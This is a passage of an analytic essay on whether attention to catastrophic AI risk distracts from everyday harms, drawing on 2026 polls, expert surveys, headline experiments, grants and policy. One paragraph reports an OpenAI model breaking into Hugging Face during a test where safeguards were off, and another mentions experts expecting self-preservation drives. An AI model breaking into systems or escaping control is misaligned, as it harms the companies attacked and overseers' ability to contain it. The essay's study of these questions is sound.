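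Politics may be linking worries about everyday and catastrophic AI harms. Conservatives in that study worried slightly less than others about discrimination and inequality, but no less about superintelligence. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share among conservatives has stayed at about 45%. If this continues, the same people may increasingly hold both worries for reasons that have more to do with politics than with AI.

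Experts divide more sharply, but over a different question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, and their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and thought that others overstate catastrophic risks. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. This fits the suggestion that the two groups differ mainly over whether AI will escape control. But none of the nine statements Field asked about mentioned bias, misinformation or privacy, so the survey can't show whether people who feared losing control cared less about those. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and fewer than a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers.

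Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of the experts, power centralisation by 23.5%, disinformation and influence by 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities by 21.6% each. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Three of these five risks correspond roughly to gradual disempowerment, mass persuasion and epistemic degradation, so the harms that are hardest to classify are also among those that most concerned the experts.

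### How wording makes or hides a division

In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views can be consistent, because people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention. But a pollster who asked only one of these questions could present the same experts as alarmed or as sceptical, depending on which one they asked.

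Three American polls from 2026 show how much results can vary. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adults in February and March about technology in general. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, after a wave of warnings about rogue AI agents.

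| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity than about people using AI to harm it | 33% |

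Opinion may have changed between the polls, but wording probably explains much of the gap. People can be concerned about a danger without thinking it likely. They can also believe that AI *could* threaten survival without believing that any technology *will* end it.

The last question in the table creates a division by making people choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between that worry and human misuse, only a third picked it, and 52% picked misuse. If everyone rated their worry about misuse 8 out of 10 and their worry about autonomous AI 7, a forced choice would show 100% picking misuse and hide their worry about autonomous AI.

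A broad question can hide the division between catastrophic and everyday concerns. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel, 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited, and 37% said equally concerned and excited. Someone afraid of extinction and someone afraid of losing her job would give the same answer. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, although negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey.

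Polls also tend to count people who are only "somewhat" concerned as concerned. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), a survey of 1,519 people, found that 86% were concerned about misinformation and 81% about bias, but only 58% were very or extremely concerned about misinformation. Counting people who are somewhat concerned increases the overlap between worries, even if the worries are unrelated. In YouGov's poll, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41% about human extinction. If the two worries were unrelated, 34% of people (0.84 × 0.41) would still have both.

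### The case that catastrophe distracts

People have made the distraction argument since at least the 2023 quarrel, and it returned in the autumn of 2026. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made it in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse, but he thinks that if all the panic is about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to discuss the many other effects already on their way. On jobs, he wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. This example suits his argument because companies are making those choices now, and a policy that arrives in ten years will be too late to affect many of them.

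The science writer Philip Ball (2026) gives some reasons why catastrophe might get more attention than everyday harms in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He points out that predictions of doom or utopia get more clicks than descriptions of AI as a useful tool. He discusses Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic engineer who put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at 10% or more. Ball thinks Hubinger was sincere, but complains that no one seemed curious about how he arrived at the number. Meanwhile, he argues that fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images need urgent legislation. Drawing on the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, Ball suggests that talk of extinction may give companies a smokescreen, whether they intend it or not, and may even help them sell their products by making the technology seem powerful.

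Ball's other argument doesn't depend on attention being scarce. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test, many reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. The break-in got plenty of attention, but readers may have blamed the model when they should have blamed the company's security. Both can be at fault, and a model that breaks into another company when security is weak is a reason to improve security and to worry about the model.

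Even if Mollick and Ball are right that the two kinds of harm compete for resources, this would not show that they are separate categories. A town that spends more on one road may spend less on schools, but it may also delay repairs to another road. A lack of competition would not show that the harms form a single category either. After a bad storm, voters may become more willing to pay for both flood defences and fire engines, even though the two serve different purposes.

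### What alarming headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim on individuals in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks from AI, one about immediate risks and one about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

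Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* risks. The last column adjusts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

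| Rating of immediate risks | Scale | Change from control group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, third experiment | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood, second experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, second experiment | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline (p = 0.051) |
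| Impact, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

If distraction had occurred, these ratings should have fallen, but only one did. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance, so it isn't easy to dismiss, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Based on its p-value of 0.45, the true effect in the third experiment was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points. Participants also considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

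The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias, though years of such headlines might have a different effect. A bigger limitation is that participants can rate both kinds of risk 10 out of 10, while newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have limited time for meetings. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, which are closer to real choices, but their article's test for distraction uses ratings. Hoes qualifies her own summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

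Fear of extinction also seems to take up little of voters' political attention. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out, while about 2% thought extinction likely and included it. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction therefore ranked AI that highly, hardly more than among voters in general. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Everyday worries have not faded. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, though we can't tell from this trend whether it would have risen further without the talk of extinction.

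### Newspapers, grants and laws

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the claim that reading about AI extinction risk distracts individuals from everyday harms, but do not show how attention to that risk affects funding, expertise and regulation. The evidence is weaker for institutions such as parliaments because researchers cannot run the same kind of randomized experiment on them.

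AI catastrophe gets a lot of coverage. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the Washington Post described elite American universities in 2023 as "fixated on the AI apocalypse", and quoted critics who thought this excluded other catastrophes. But a story about extinction may displace one on an unrelated subject rather than one about biased hiring software. A proper test of displacement would count stories about bias, fraud and other present harms before and after each surge in coverage of catastrophe, allowing for the growth in AI news overall. Some of the attention evidently extends to everyday harms, since Ball's column and Mollick's interview both discussed them in response to the latest alarm.

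Some early evidence on funding also goes against the claim. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the public warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the DAIR Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. However, foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and one that already cared about discrimination is perhaps the least likely to be distracted from it. Counts of research papers don't settle the matter either. Safety papers have overtaken ethics papers, but few of the safety papers are mainly about catastrophe.

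Lawmakers have often dealt with both kinds of harm together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered dangerous models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and the European Union's AI Act has rules for both. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days after Biden's order, gives the distraction claim more support. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to catastrophe. The government said it didn't mean to minimise bias or misinformation, which it thought other international and national processes could handle better. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

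Britain's decision in 2025 to remove bias from its AI institute's remit is probably the best example for people who think concern about catastrophe distracts governments from present harms. But the institute kept responsibility for some present harms, such as fraud, and the example would be much stronger if the programmes now responsible for bias turned out to have lost staff or money while the institute grew.
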